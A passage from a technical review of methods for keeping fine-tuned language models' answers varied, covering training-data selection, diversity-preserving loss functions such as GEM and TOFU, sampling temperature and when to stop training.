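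The general reasoning score is an average over twelve tests outside math. Reinforcement learning had raised the base model's average from 33.8 to 43.8. The 39,000 pairs contain about four correct responses for each problem the model could solve. The result shows that more responses per problem help when the data budget can grow, but not whether using the same budget for new problems would have helped more.

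The researchers attribute the improvement to rare methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each response and found that larger datasets covered more of the uncommon ones. But a method counted as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large would cover more methods even if the proportions stayed the same. Their better evidence is that models trained on more responses used the rare methods more often on new tasks and solved more questions with them. However, a model could use a wider range of methods over a whole test and still give the same answer every time to any one question.

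### Selecting responses by their route

Developers often have more correct responses than they can train on, and which ones they keep can matter as much as how many. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, developed a selection rule that needs no language model:

1. Split each response into steps, and use fixed rules to label each step as, for example, setup, computation, checking or backtracking.
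2. Turn the frequencies, order and branching of these steps into a list of numbers, called a fingerprint.
3. Group similar fingerprints into clusters, and give each cluster a share of the budget in proportion to its size.
4. Within each cluster, start with the response nearest the center, then repeatedly add the one farthest from those already chosen.

The comparison set, called "similar", was equally large and contained the responses nearest the center of the whole pool. Models trained on each set then went through identical reinforcement learning. On generated puzzles of kinds absent from the SFT data, Olmo 3 7B's pass@8 was 16.9 points higher with the diverse set than with the similar set. Across all the puzzles, 1,133 were solved only by the model trained on the diverse set and 53 only by the other model.

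The diverse sets still helped when a single teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote every response. They raised the average pass@8 of a student of the same size by 3.4 to 6.2 points on ten math competitions.

The similar set is an unrealistic baseline because few developers would deliberately choose the most typical responses. A fairer test on three public datasets compared the rule with random choice and several other selection methods. The rule led to higher average scores after reinforcement learning in every comparison, with relative gains of 1.2 to 10.8 percent. Each condition had one training run, so the smaller gains may be noise.

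Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied SFT gives reinforcement learning more to work with. Their method compares attempts at the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a prompt if all the attempts succeed or all fail. With success probability p and G attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model attempts a problem eight times, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99 percent when it solves the problem half the time, and 34 percent when it solves it either 5 or 95 percent of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on diverse responses had mixed results on 54.7 percent of 64 math prompts, compared with 46.9 percent for the model trained on similar responses. The model trained on diverse responses had slightly lower average accuracy, so a developer who chose between the two on accuracy would have picked the worse starting point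 for reinforcement learning.

The evidence about output diversity is more limited. After reinforcement learning, correct answers from the Qwen students trained on the diverse sets varied 15 to 17 percent more in wording over the first 128 words, but 4 to 6 percent more over 512 words. The researchers didn't count how many distinct approaches each model took to a problem.

In their experiments, with the number of pairs fixed, widening the SFT data from 16 to 399 kinds of puzzle added at most 6.4 points to a student's pass@64 on other puzzles. Taking the responses from twelve teachers instead of one added about 18. Once the prompts cover a reasonable range, varying the responses may therefore help more than widening that range further.

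### Data with many valid answers

Math solutions differ in method but usually share a final answer, whereas in stories and advice the answers themselves can differ. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's range of answers follows the range in its training data. Each training set had about 200,000 short stories, divided evenly among 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied topics wrote stories on more varied topics. The same happened when the researchers changed the number of personas.

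In another experiment, models wrote less varied stories when they were trained on more instruction data or fit that data more closely. A larger data budget can therefore reduce output diversity further if the added responses are of the same few kinds.

*Spectrum Tuning* uses tasks chosen because they have many valid answers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers by individual people, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by several outputs in random order. In the instrument example, the description might be "the first instrument a music teacher recommends to a seven-year-old", followed by piano, ukulele, piano and recorder. The loss covers only the outputs. For the first output, the model sees only the description, so it does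 best by spreading its probability over the plausible answers. On later outputs, it learns to adjust its estimate to the examples it has already seen.

The researchers tested three model families on 22 tasks whose answers a program could check. They drew 100 answers per task and counted the different valid ones:

| Model | Description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 |
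| Ordinary instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning, loss on the first output only | 37.9 | 44.0 |

With only a description, the base models rarely produced a valid answer, which explains much of the large gap in the first column. With three examples, Spectrum Tuning beat the base models by only five answers. With only a description, it did no better than the version trained on one output per sequence. Putting several outputs in one sequence therefore helped only when the prompt contained examples, and the choice of tasks seems to explain the rest of the improvement. In a test with about 3,900 sequences, Spectrum data gave 21.8 valid answers from a description, while data with single correct answers gave 12.7.

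The resulting models are less useful as assistants. They often ignore requests such as "in five words", and on general tests they perform about as well as their base models and worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers might need separate models for giving the single best answer and for producing the range of possible answers.

The annotation method of Springer and colleagues tries to avoid that choice by separating what a response is about from how well the model writes it. If z stands for the content and y for the full response, the target is

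$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

R is the base model's distribution over content, and Q is the distribution of responses in the fine-tuning data given the content. In the instrument example, z is the instrument and y is the written advice. Ordinary SFT on the narrow teacher's responses would teach the model to write well, but also to recommend piano 90 percent of the time. The annotation method is meant to teach the writing while keeping the base model's proportions of instruments.

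A separate language model adds short tags for attributes such as topic, location and characters to passages throughout the pretraining data, and the base model learns to predict these tags before the text. The fine-tuning responses also have tags, but the loss is not computed on the tags, so SFT doesn't directly train the model to prefer those in the fine-tuning data. To answer a prompt, the finished model first samples tags and then writes a response that fits them.

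In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary SFT lowered the average entropy of story features such as genre and location from 8.56 to 6.88. The annotation method kept it at 8.30, avoiding about 85 percent of that loss. Accuracy on grade-school math was 36.4 percent with the annotation method and 35.4 percent with ordinary SFT. But tagging only the fine-tuning data left diversity close to the level after ordinary SFT, so the method is of little use to someone starting from an existing base model. The largest model tested was also small and was pretrained on only 50 billion tokens.

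### Extra responses that add little

Paraphrases are the easiest way to waste the budget. When Ju and colleagues picked the two solutions with the most distant full-text embeddings, a language model judged the strategies to be different in only 40 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for random pairs and 53 percent for pairs picked by their own measure. The 53 percent is hard to reconcile with their finding that 58 percent of problems had only one strategy, so the count of different strategies evidently depends on the judge. It is worth reading a few dozen sets of responses before paying for thousands.

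Sampling more responses from a narrow teacher is nearly as wasteful. Even sixteen responses from the teacher in the table have only a 20 percent chance of including all three instruments. Getting responses from different writers, or requesting a specific alternative, will usually take less of the budget than sampling until a rare answer appears.

Wrong answers are a harder case, because they improved generalization in Hou and colleagues' largest dataset. About 98,000 of its 138,000 responses had wrong final answers, and the researchers suggest that these still contained useful correct steps. That may be true of math reasoning, but a bad recommendation or a false claim about history has no correct steps to offset the error. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), doubling a varied SFT set of mixed quality hardly changed average accuracy and lowered math accuracy by 4.9 percent.

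Covering many subjects may not be enough to improve a training set. In *s1* (2025), training on 1,000 reasoning examples spread evenly over subject areas worked about as badly as training on 1,000 chosen at random. Selecting for quality, difficulty and variety together gave the best results.

### How to split the budget

| Task | Where to spend |
|---|---|
| One right answer in a fixed format, such as extracting dates | One response per prompt, with varied instructions and wording |
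| Math and code, when users take the first answer | New problems first, then extra solutions when good problems run out |
| Math and code, when users sample many answers or reinforcement learning follows | Two to four solutions to problems with different methods, and one to the rest |
| Stories, advice and contested questions | Around eight responses by different writers to some prompts, and one to the rest |

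For advice requests, a developer with a budget of 2,400 prompt-response pairs could start with 1,600 prompts that have one response each and 100 prompts that have eight. This keeps two thirds of the budget for breadth. The 100 repeated prompts should cover the main kinds of request, since eight different responses about instruments won't teach a model to vary its advice on cooking eggs.

The recommendation for math has some experimental support, though the datasets were small. Ju and colleagues found that several selected solutions per problem beat one, both in their main comparison with 300 pairs and in a larger one with 3,000. For stories and advice, the recommended split is based on the arithmetic and on the finding that a model's topics follow its data. No published experiment appears to have varied only the number of responses per prompt, while keeping the number of open-ended pairs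 fixed, and measured repeated answers to new prompts.

A developer can run that experiment on a small scale by training one copy of the base model on 2,400 prompts with one response each and another on 300 prompts with eight responses each, using the same pool of writers for both. If the two copies give equally varied good answers to new prompts, the student is already combining what it learns from different prompts, and the rest of the budget should go to more prompts.

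## Loss functions designed to preserve output diversity

A developer can change the loss while keeping the same prompts and responses. Cross-entropy trains a model to reproduce the proportions in the data when the model pools answers from many prompts, but it drives the probability of a memorized response toward 1. Researchers have proposed several replacements, most of which push less hard on tokens the model already predicts well. These slow memorization, but the loss is still lowest when the memorized response has probability 1.

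Below, p is the distribution of answers in the data, f is the model's distribution, and y is the reference token at a given position.

### Why an entropy bonus is risky

The obvious remedy rewards the model for having high entropy, with a weight c:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln f(y) - c\,H(f)$$

A drawback of the entropy bonus is that it pushes the model toward giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, whether the token is "ukulele" or a fragment of computer code. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing the KL divergence to a uniform distribution.

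For a token j that never occurs in the data, a training step of size 1 changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_j = f_j\left[c\,(-\ln f_j - H) - 1\right]$$

This is positive whenever the token's probability is below e^(−H − 1/c), so training lifts every senseless token up to that floor. The floor is tiny, but a Llama vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The table shows the lowest-loss solution for data in the careful writers' proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

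| Weight of the bonus | Total probability of senseless tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 0.25% |
| 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 18% |

In return, the probability is spread only slightly more evenly among the good answers. Even at a weight of 0.10, the entropy among the three instruments rises only from 1.03 to 1.04. The result is even worse if the model memorizes a single response, because all the other tokens end up equally likely, whether they are "ukulele" or nonsense.

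Real fine-tuning stops well before this solution, but experiments show the same sensitivity to the weight of the entropy bonus. Wang, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model and found that small weights barely raised entropy, while weights of 0.08 or more made it explode. A weight of 0.06 kept training stable but did not improve pass@32, and it lowered average accuracy on three tests outside math from 51.3 to 50.4 percent. When they applied the bonus only to the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy, that average rose to 52.3 percent. A model that Li and colleagues trained with an entropy bonus inserted stray syllables from other languages and a piece of a programming term into an otherwise fluent answer about Atlantis.

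Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradient of the entropy, which grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero. Klypa and Cherednichenko object that training works through the logits, where that gradient shrinks to zero. They are right about the gradient, but the failure still occurs because cross-entropy's downward push on a rare token shrinks slightly faster, so the entropy bonus still outweighs it below the floor.

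### GEM

Li and colleagues designed GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximization, to get the benefit of an entropy term without lifting the tail in this way. They set it up as a game between the model f and a second distribution q, which they call a controller:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim q}\left[\ln f(y') - \ln f(y)\right] \qquad\qquad \max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q}\left[\ln f(y')\right] + \beta H(q)$$

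The first objective makes reference tokens more likely and the controller's tokens less likely. The second makes the controller choose tokens that the model currently favors, with β setting how widely it spreads its choices. The best controller has a simple formula:

$$q_j = \frac{f_j^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k f_k^{1/\beta}}$$

Li and colleagues use β = 0.7, which makes q a sharpened copy of the model, identical to the model sampled at a temperature of 0.7. GEM therefore needs no second network. Each update has four steps:

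1. Run the model on the prompt and the earlier reference tokens to get f.
2. Sharpen f to get q, and hold q fixed for this step.
3. Raise the logit of the reference token in proportion to 1 − q(y), and lower every other logit in proportion to its probability under q.
4. Update the weights and go on to the next batch.

Cross-entropy does the same with f in place of q. In the earlier example, where four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is the label, cross-entropy changes the logits by −0.40, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.10. GEM changes them by −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, so it lowers the logit of the most likely wrong token more than cross-entropy does, and that of the least likely token less.

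If the data covers every answer, the game reaches equilibrium when the model's probabilities are proportional to p raised to the power β. For the careful writers, that gives piano 0.45, ukulele 0.31 and recorder 0.24, a flatter distribution than the data's. Li and colleagues prove that the same distribution also minimizes reverse KL with an entropy bonus. Developers can't minimize this objective directly because it requires the data's log-probabilities, and they have only samples.

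The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and three passes over about 61,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public set of model-written responses:

| | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, one sample | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Chat win rate against GPT-4, one sample | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Chat win rate, best of 32 | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| Grade-school math, pass@16 | 88.8 | 91.1 |

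Single answers were about as good as before, and the gains came with repeated sampling. Two common regularizers, weight decay and random noise added to the input embeddings, left entropy at 0.41 and 0.43. GEM ran nearly as fast as cross-entropy and needed about 2 GB of extra memory in a setup that used more than 100 GB.

### What GEM amounts to

Klypa and Cherednichenko proved in 2026 that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy with the logits divided by β:

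$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} \;\equiv\; -\beta \ln q(y), \qquad q = \text{softmax}(z/\beta)$$

The proof takes one line per loss. For both, the derivative with respect to logit j is q_j minus 1 if j is the reference token, and q_j otherwise. A developer can therefore implement GEM by dividing the logits by 0.7 during training, computing the ordinary loss, and leaving the logits undivided when sampling. (The original experiments also multiplied each term by a weight, but it was nearly constant.)

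This makes the limits of the method easy to see. When a prompt has one memorized response, the loss is lowest when q gives that response a probability of 1, and q can only do so if f does too. GEM has the same endpoint as cross-entropy on such data, and whatever it preserves depends on training stopping short:

| Probability of the memorized answer under q | Left for the two other answers under q | Left for them under the model |
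|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2% | 7.5% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Li and colleagues motivate GEM partly with a stopping rule, under which training on a token ends once it is the model's top choice. This rule applies only when β = 0. At β = 0.7, training on the token has no such stopping point, and Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute GEM's practical benefit to the small number of updates in SFT and to noise in the optimization.

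### Focal loss and TOFU

Focal loss comes from computer vision, where researchers used it to train on images in which some categories are rare. It multiplies the cross-entropy term by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} = -(1 - f(y))^{\gamma} \ln f(y)$$

The gradient is cross-entropy's gradient multiplied by

$$g(f) = (1-f)^{\gamma} - \gamma f (1-f)^{\gamma-1} \ln f$$

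where f now stands for the probability of the reference token. With γ = 3, the setting Klypa and Cherednichenko chose, the multiplier is 1.11 for a token with a probability of 0.01, 1.29 at 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Rare tokens therefore gain less than a third in weight, while training nearly ceases on tokens the model already expects.

TOFU (tempered focal loss), their own proposal, multiplies GEM's gradient by the same factor:

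$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TOFU}} = -g(f(y))\,\beta \ln q(y)$$

Training treats g as a constant at each step. Using the sharpened probability directly in the focal factor would give too much weight to the hardest tokens, because sharpening makes small probabilities even smaller.

With unlimited data, each of these losses produces a model whose output distribution is flatter than that of its data. The next table gives the proportions that minimize each loss for the careful writers, who now also answer "drill" one time in a thousand, and for the narrow teacher. It uses β = 0.7 for GEM and β = 0.8 and γ = 3 for TOFU.

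| Loss | Piano, ukulele, recorder from careful writers | "Drill" | Piano, ukulele, recorder from the narrow teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| GEM | 0.45, 0.31, 0.24 | 0.6% | 0.80, 0.15, 0.06 |
| Focal | 0.41, 0.33, 0.26 | 0.14% | 0.62, 0.28, 0.10 |
| TOFU | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.4% | 0.60, 0.28, 0.12 |

Changing the loss can partly offset a narrow teacher if the teacher gives the other answers at least occasionally, but no loss in the table can restore an answer that is missing from the data. The flattening also makes mistakes more common, and with GEM the rarest mistake becomes six times as common.

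Klypa and Cherednichenko compared the losses on six models fine-tuned on Alpaca. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality | Short prompts: overlap | Short prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Focal | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
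| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs, so a lower score means more variety. A language model rated quality from 0 to 5. TOFU had the least overlap of the usable methods on every model, but it lowered quality by about 0.2 points.

TOFU's advantage over GEM is smaller for diversity of content than for diversity of wording. On NoveltyBench, which counts the answers with different meanings among ten samples, Mistral-12B scored 6.6 when trained with cross-entropy, 8.0 with GEM and 8.2 with TOFU. When asked for a joke, the cross-entropy model produced the same one about a chicken at a séance four times in ten. The TOFU model produced many more distinct jokes, but several made no sense, such as one about firefighters having nine lives.

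Models trained with these losses also need to be checked for safety. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured how often models complied with malicious instructions. For Qwen-3-8B, which its developers had already trained to refuse, the rate was 54 percent after fine-tuning with cross-entropy, 57 percent with TOFU and 62 percent with GEM. For Phi-4-14B, the rates were 49, 52 and 57 percent.

On math, TOFU had the highest pass@16 in all nine combinations of three models and three tests. Its average gain over cross-entropy was 3.7 points, and its largest was from 30.9 to 38.6 percent. GEM scored slightly below cross-entropy on average. But the researchers sampled the cross-entropy models at temperature 1.0 and the GEM and TOFU models at 0.3, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with that of the temperature. They used the lower temperature because GEM and TOFU gave unstable results at 1.0.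 These models have flatter output distributions and evidently produced too many wrong tokens, one of which can ruin a long solution.

### λ-PR

Verine and colleagues took a different starting point. They argue that several earlier modifications of cross-entropy favor precision (how many of the model's outputs are plausible) over recall (how much of the target distribution the model covers), and they altered those losses to favor recall. Their combined version, λ-PR, is cross-entropy with a weight on each token. In Klypa and Cherednichenko's notation, the weight for the token at position l of a response with L tokens is

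$$w = \lambda^{(l-1)/L} \cdot \mathbb{1}[f \le \delta] \cdot \frac{f}{\alpha + (1-\alpha) f}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\alpha \lambda^{1/L}}{1-(1-\alpha)\lambda^{1/L}}$$

λ sets the balance between precision and recall, and α lies between 0 and 1. The middle factor drops any token whose probability already exceeds the cutoff δ, so the model gets no further training on it. The last factor reduces the weight of very unlikely tokens, which may be errors in the data.

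λ-PR gained by far the most variety in the six-model comparison and lost too much quality for the result to be usable. Its stories scored below those of the models before fine-tuning. Knowledge suffered as well. OLMo-2-13B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 39 percent after λ-PR and 59 percent after cross-entropy.

That verdict is somewhat harsh, because Verine and colleagues recommend training for coverage and then lowering the temperature to recover precision. Klypa and Cherednichenko used the published settings but sampled all the stories and short prompts at temperature 1. That is a poor temperature for deploying λ-PR, and the comparison doesn't show how it would perform at 0.5.

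### Losses that treat positions differently

All the losses so far apply one rule at every position, even where only one continuation makes sense.

SED-SFT, from Chen and colleagues, adds a penalty only at positions with room for choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left[-\ln f_t(y_t) + M_t\left(f_t(y_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

The mask M is 1 where the two most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the penalty applies to about 30 percent of positions. The quadratic term pulls the reference token's probability toward one half, but cross-entropy always outweighs it, so a memorized token's probability still rises to 1, but more slowly. The combined gradient is 28 percent of cross-entropy's alone at a probability of 0.9, and 3 percent at 0.99.

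SED-SFT was tested by fine-tuning two instruction-tuned models on 20,000 math examples and then applying reinforcement learning. It scored slightly lower than cross-entropy after SFT but higher after reinforcement learning. Averaged over eight tests, its final lead was 2.06 points on Llama-3.2-3B (37.71 against 35.65) and 1.20 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (57.20 against 56.00). The Llama model's answers to competition problems also overlapped less with one another, with a Self-BLEU of 35.6 against 43.1 for cross-entropy. Without SED-SFT's mask, the Llama model finished at 35.10, below cross-entropy's 35.65.

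The 2.06-point gain depends on a well-chosen setting. Applying the penalty to 20 or 50 percent of positions instead of 30 cut the gain to almost nothing, and applying it to 80 percent left the model 1.5 points behind cross-entropy. Measuring room for choice by the single most likely token instead of the top two lowered the score by three points, which left the model a point behind cross-entropy. A developer with a different model would have to search for the setting again, and each trial requires a reinforcement learning run.

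CurioSFT, from Wang, Gu and colleagues, has the model learn from a softened copy of itself. At each step it works as follows:

1. A slowly updated copy of the model acts as teacher and computes its entropy H at each position.
2. A formula sets how much higher the entropy should be, in nats:

$$\Delta = \frac{0.5}{1 + e^{-2(H - 1.2)}}$$

3. A search finds the temperature, between 1.1 and 1.5, that comes closest to raising the teacher's entropy by that amount.
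4. The loss is cross-entropy plus half the squared difference between the student's and the softened teacher's log-probabilities for the reference token.

The target's entropy rises by 0.21 nats where the teacher's entropy is 1.03, the careful writers' level, but by only 0.08 where it is 0.38, the narrowed model's level. This protects facts and numbers, where entropy should be low. But CurioSFT therefore does least where the model has already narrowed, so it can preserve alternatives but is poorly suited to restoring them. Softening by temperature keeps the tokens in their original order, which an entropy bonus doesn't. Wang, Gu and colleagues prove that, for a single next-token choice, it also achieves a given rise in entropy with the smallest change, as measured by KL divergence.

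They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1:

| Average on math tests | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| GEM | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| CurioSFT | 51.0 | 58.7 |

GEM had the highest entropy after SFT (0.66, against 0.43 for CurioSFT and 0.31 for cross-entropy) but not the best scores, so more entropy isn't always better. The base model's entropy was only 0.15, which doesn't fit the claim that SFT collapses it. Learning to write long reasoning traces seems to have raised entropy here under every loss. CurioSFT's gains after reinforcement learning were smaller on two other models (2.3 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.0 on Llama-3.1-8B). Each CurioSFT training step took 53.9 seconds instead of 43.2. Using the current model as its own teacher cut that to 45.5 seconds but lowered scores after SFT by about one point.

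### Keeping the base model's alternatives in proportion

Some newer losses use the original model as a guide to which alternatives are worth keeping. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, compare two of them. Both look at the ten likeliest tokens under a frozen copy of the base model, leaving out the reference token. LP-SFT penalizes the student if its relative probabilities for those ten differ from the base model's. SRP-SFT, their own method, penalizes it only if a gap between two of them shrinks. With Δ for the difference in logits between tokens i and j, T for the frozen copy and S for the student, the penalty for a pair is

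$$\max\left(0,\; \Delta_{ij}^{T} - \Delta_{ij}^{S}\right)$$

If the base model gave "ukulele" a higher probability than "drill", the student must favor "ukulele" at least as strongly. The developer can compute the frozen copy's logits once and store them.

After one pass over UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 on a stricter version of HumanEval was 83.9 percent with SRP-SFT, 81.7 with LP-SFT and 69.6 with cross-entropy. The base model scored 71.6. These are large gains, but neither penalty controls the total probability of the alternatives. A model could satisfy both perfectly while giving its ten alternatives a combined probability of one in a million. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report accuracy and pass@k, but not how varied the answers are.

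*PriFT* (2026) weights each token's loss by how plausible the pretrained model found that token. DFT, a popular loss, uses the current model's own probability instead. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PriFT kept a broader spread of entropy than DFT, which left many tokens with almost none, and PriFT's pass@k stayed strong up to 64 samples. DFT's low entropy makes sense because it trains hardest on what the model already expects, the reverse of focal loss. In Chen and colleagues' tests, DFT had by far the best accuracy after SFT, but on Llama it finished 4.7 points below cross-entropy after reinforcement learning.

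### How the methods compare

The third column gives the push toward a reference token that already has a probability of 0.9, as a percentage of the push under cross-entropy. It assumes that a single alternative token has the remaining 0.1.

| Method | Change to cross-entropy | Push at 0.9 | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Adds a reward for entropy (weight 0.1) | 80 | Negligible | Lifts senseless tokens |
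| GEM | Divides logits by 0.7 in training | 42 | Negligible | Results vary widely between studies |
| Focal | Shrinks the loss on well-predicted tokens | 0.4 | Negligible | Less variety than TOFU |
| TOFU | Combines GEM and focal | 0.2 | Negligible | Unstable on math at temperature 1 |
| λ-PR | Drops tokens above a cutoff | 0 above the cutoff | Negligible | Large loss of quality at temperature 1 |
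| SED-SFT | Adds a penalty at uncertain positions | 28 where it applies | Negligible | Sensitive to its settings |
| CurioSFT | Adds a softened copy of the model as teacher | Varies | 25% more time | Does little where the model is already narrow |

GEM has had the most independent tests, and they disagree:

| Test of GEM | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, code, pass@100 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
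| Wang, Zhao and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, code, pass@4 | 69.6 | 46.3 |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math after reinforcement learning | 53.7 | 56.2 |
| Chen and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, math after reinforcement learning | 56.0 | 55.5 |
| Chen and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, math after reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 32.7 |

All but the first of these results come from papers that propose a competing method, whose developers have less reason to tune GEM carefully. The length of training may matter more. Li and colleagues made three passes over UltraFeedback, and Wang, Gu and colleagues made three over their math data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues made one pass over UltraFeedback and got the worst result. Since GEM's effect depends on how far training has gone, a model's output distribution may still be too flat after one pass and about right after three. Nobody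 has tested this by comparing GEM and cross-entropy checkpoints throughout a training run.

### Whether a higher temperature would do as well

GEM aims for probabilities proportional to p raised to the power 0.7, which are exactly those of a perfectly trained cross-entropy model sampled at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If both models reached their best possible loss, a developer could get the same output distribution without GEM by training with cross-entropy and raising the sampling temperature.

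Real training stops earlier, so the two approaches can differ. If a thousand senseless tokens again have a probability of one in a million each, GEM changes each token's logit by only a few billionths per step, which leaves them about where pretraining put them. Cross-entropy training may leave them there too, but sampling the resulting model at temperature 1.43 would raise their combined probability to roughly 4 percent at each position. Li and colleagues also argue that temperature amplifies the tail while GEM preserves it, but they report no experiment testing this.

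In the main GEM experiments, the GEM and cross-entropy models were both sampled at temperature 0.6 for chat and code. If GEM resembles cross-entropy at a higher temperature, a fair comparison would have sampled the cross-entropy model at about 0.86. Raising that model's temperature might therefore have produced part of the gain in pass@100 from 75.5 to 82.5.

Two other results favor changing the training. Verine and colleagues report that their recall-oriented losses gave a substantially better tradeoff between precision and recall than cross-entropy with an adjusted temperature. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) tested what temperature an OLMo model needs to match the entropy of its training data. At the required temperature, about 1.9, the outputs were less precise than the training data and less probable according to a separate model. An adjustment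 that moved the model to the closest distribution with the required entropy did better on both measures. This is good evidence that matching entropy by temperature doesn't recover the original variety, though the alternative in that test was not a fine-tuning loss.

The missing experiment is to train one copy of a model with cross-entropy and another with GEM or TOFU, sample each at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.5, and plot quality against content diversity. The new loss is worth having only if its curve lies above the cross-entropy curve. Most of these papers compare single points at a shared temperature, which can't show this.

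A developer should first sweep the temperature of an existing cross-entropy checkpoint, because this requires no training. If the missing good answers return before nonsense appears, the developer can stop there. If nonsense appears first, GEM is the loss that takes the fewest resources to try, while TOFU has the better record on stories and short prompts. For math models that will go on to reinforcement learning, CurioSFT has the largest reported gain, although no outside group appears to have reproduced it. Any of these losses requires retuning the number of passes over the data, because a number that suits cross-entropy may end training too early.

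## Choosing when to stop training and whether to average checkpoints

The number of passes over the training data (epochs) affects how varied a model's answers are, even if the prompts, responses and loss stay the same. Accuracy on a single attempt often keeps rising after the answers have started to become less varied, so a developer who keeps only the most accurate checkpoint may keep one that has lost diversity.

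### Accuracy can rise while pass@k falls

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model for 100 epochs on about 7,500 grade-school math problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose almost throughout, although the loss on test problems soon got worse. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Their method sampled 100 solutions to each problem and used a second model, the verifier, to pick one. Because this depended on varied attempts, they stopped training the model that generated solutions after two epochs.

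Dang and colleagues studied the decline in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, training each for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased math problems from the MetaMath dataset. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier, as Gemma's solutions to each problem grew more alike.

The decline can be very large. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on 12,000 competition problems, using only the final answers and no reasoning:

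| Epochs | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

The best stopping point depends on how many answers the user will sample. It is the fourth epoch for one answer, the second for 16, and the first for 256.

When the training solutions included written reasoning, the decline nearly vanished. Pass@64 was 51.2 percent after one epoch, 61.7 after three and 60.9 after five, and the drop after three epochs is small enough to be sampling error. The model also became less confident in its most likely answers than the model trained on answers alone. The format of the responses alone can change the best stopping point, so a developer can't copy one from someone else's run.

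### Why the average success rate isn't enough

Dang and colleagues' bound on pass@k depends on the average error rate and the variance between problems. During SFT, the average error rate fell, which improves pass@k, but the variance rose as success rates on individual problems drifted toward 0 and 1. With many attempts per problem, the harm from higher variance outweighed the benefit of fewer errors.

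Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 made the last Gemma checkpoint's success rates less extreme, but the checkpoint made more mistakes on average. Dang and colleagues tried several rules for excluding unlikely tokens, and none removed this tradeoff.

Their best result with such rules was a pass@4 of about 67 percent. The same kind of model would have reached 83 percent by submitting its four most probable distinct answers instead of four random draws. It could still produce many of the alternatives, but random draws kept repeating the most probable answer. Where answers are short and easy to compare, a developer can recover some of this loss by drawing more samples and discarding duplicates before checking the rest.

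### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Dang and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. It takes each weight in an early checkpoint and the matching weight in a late one, and averages them:

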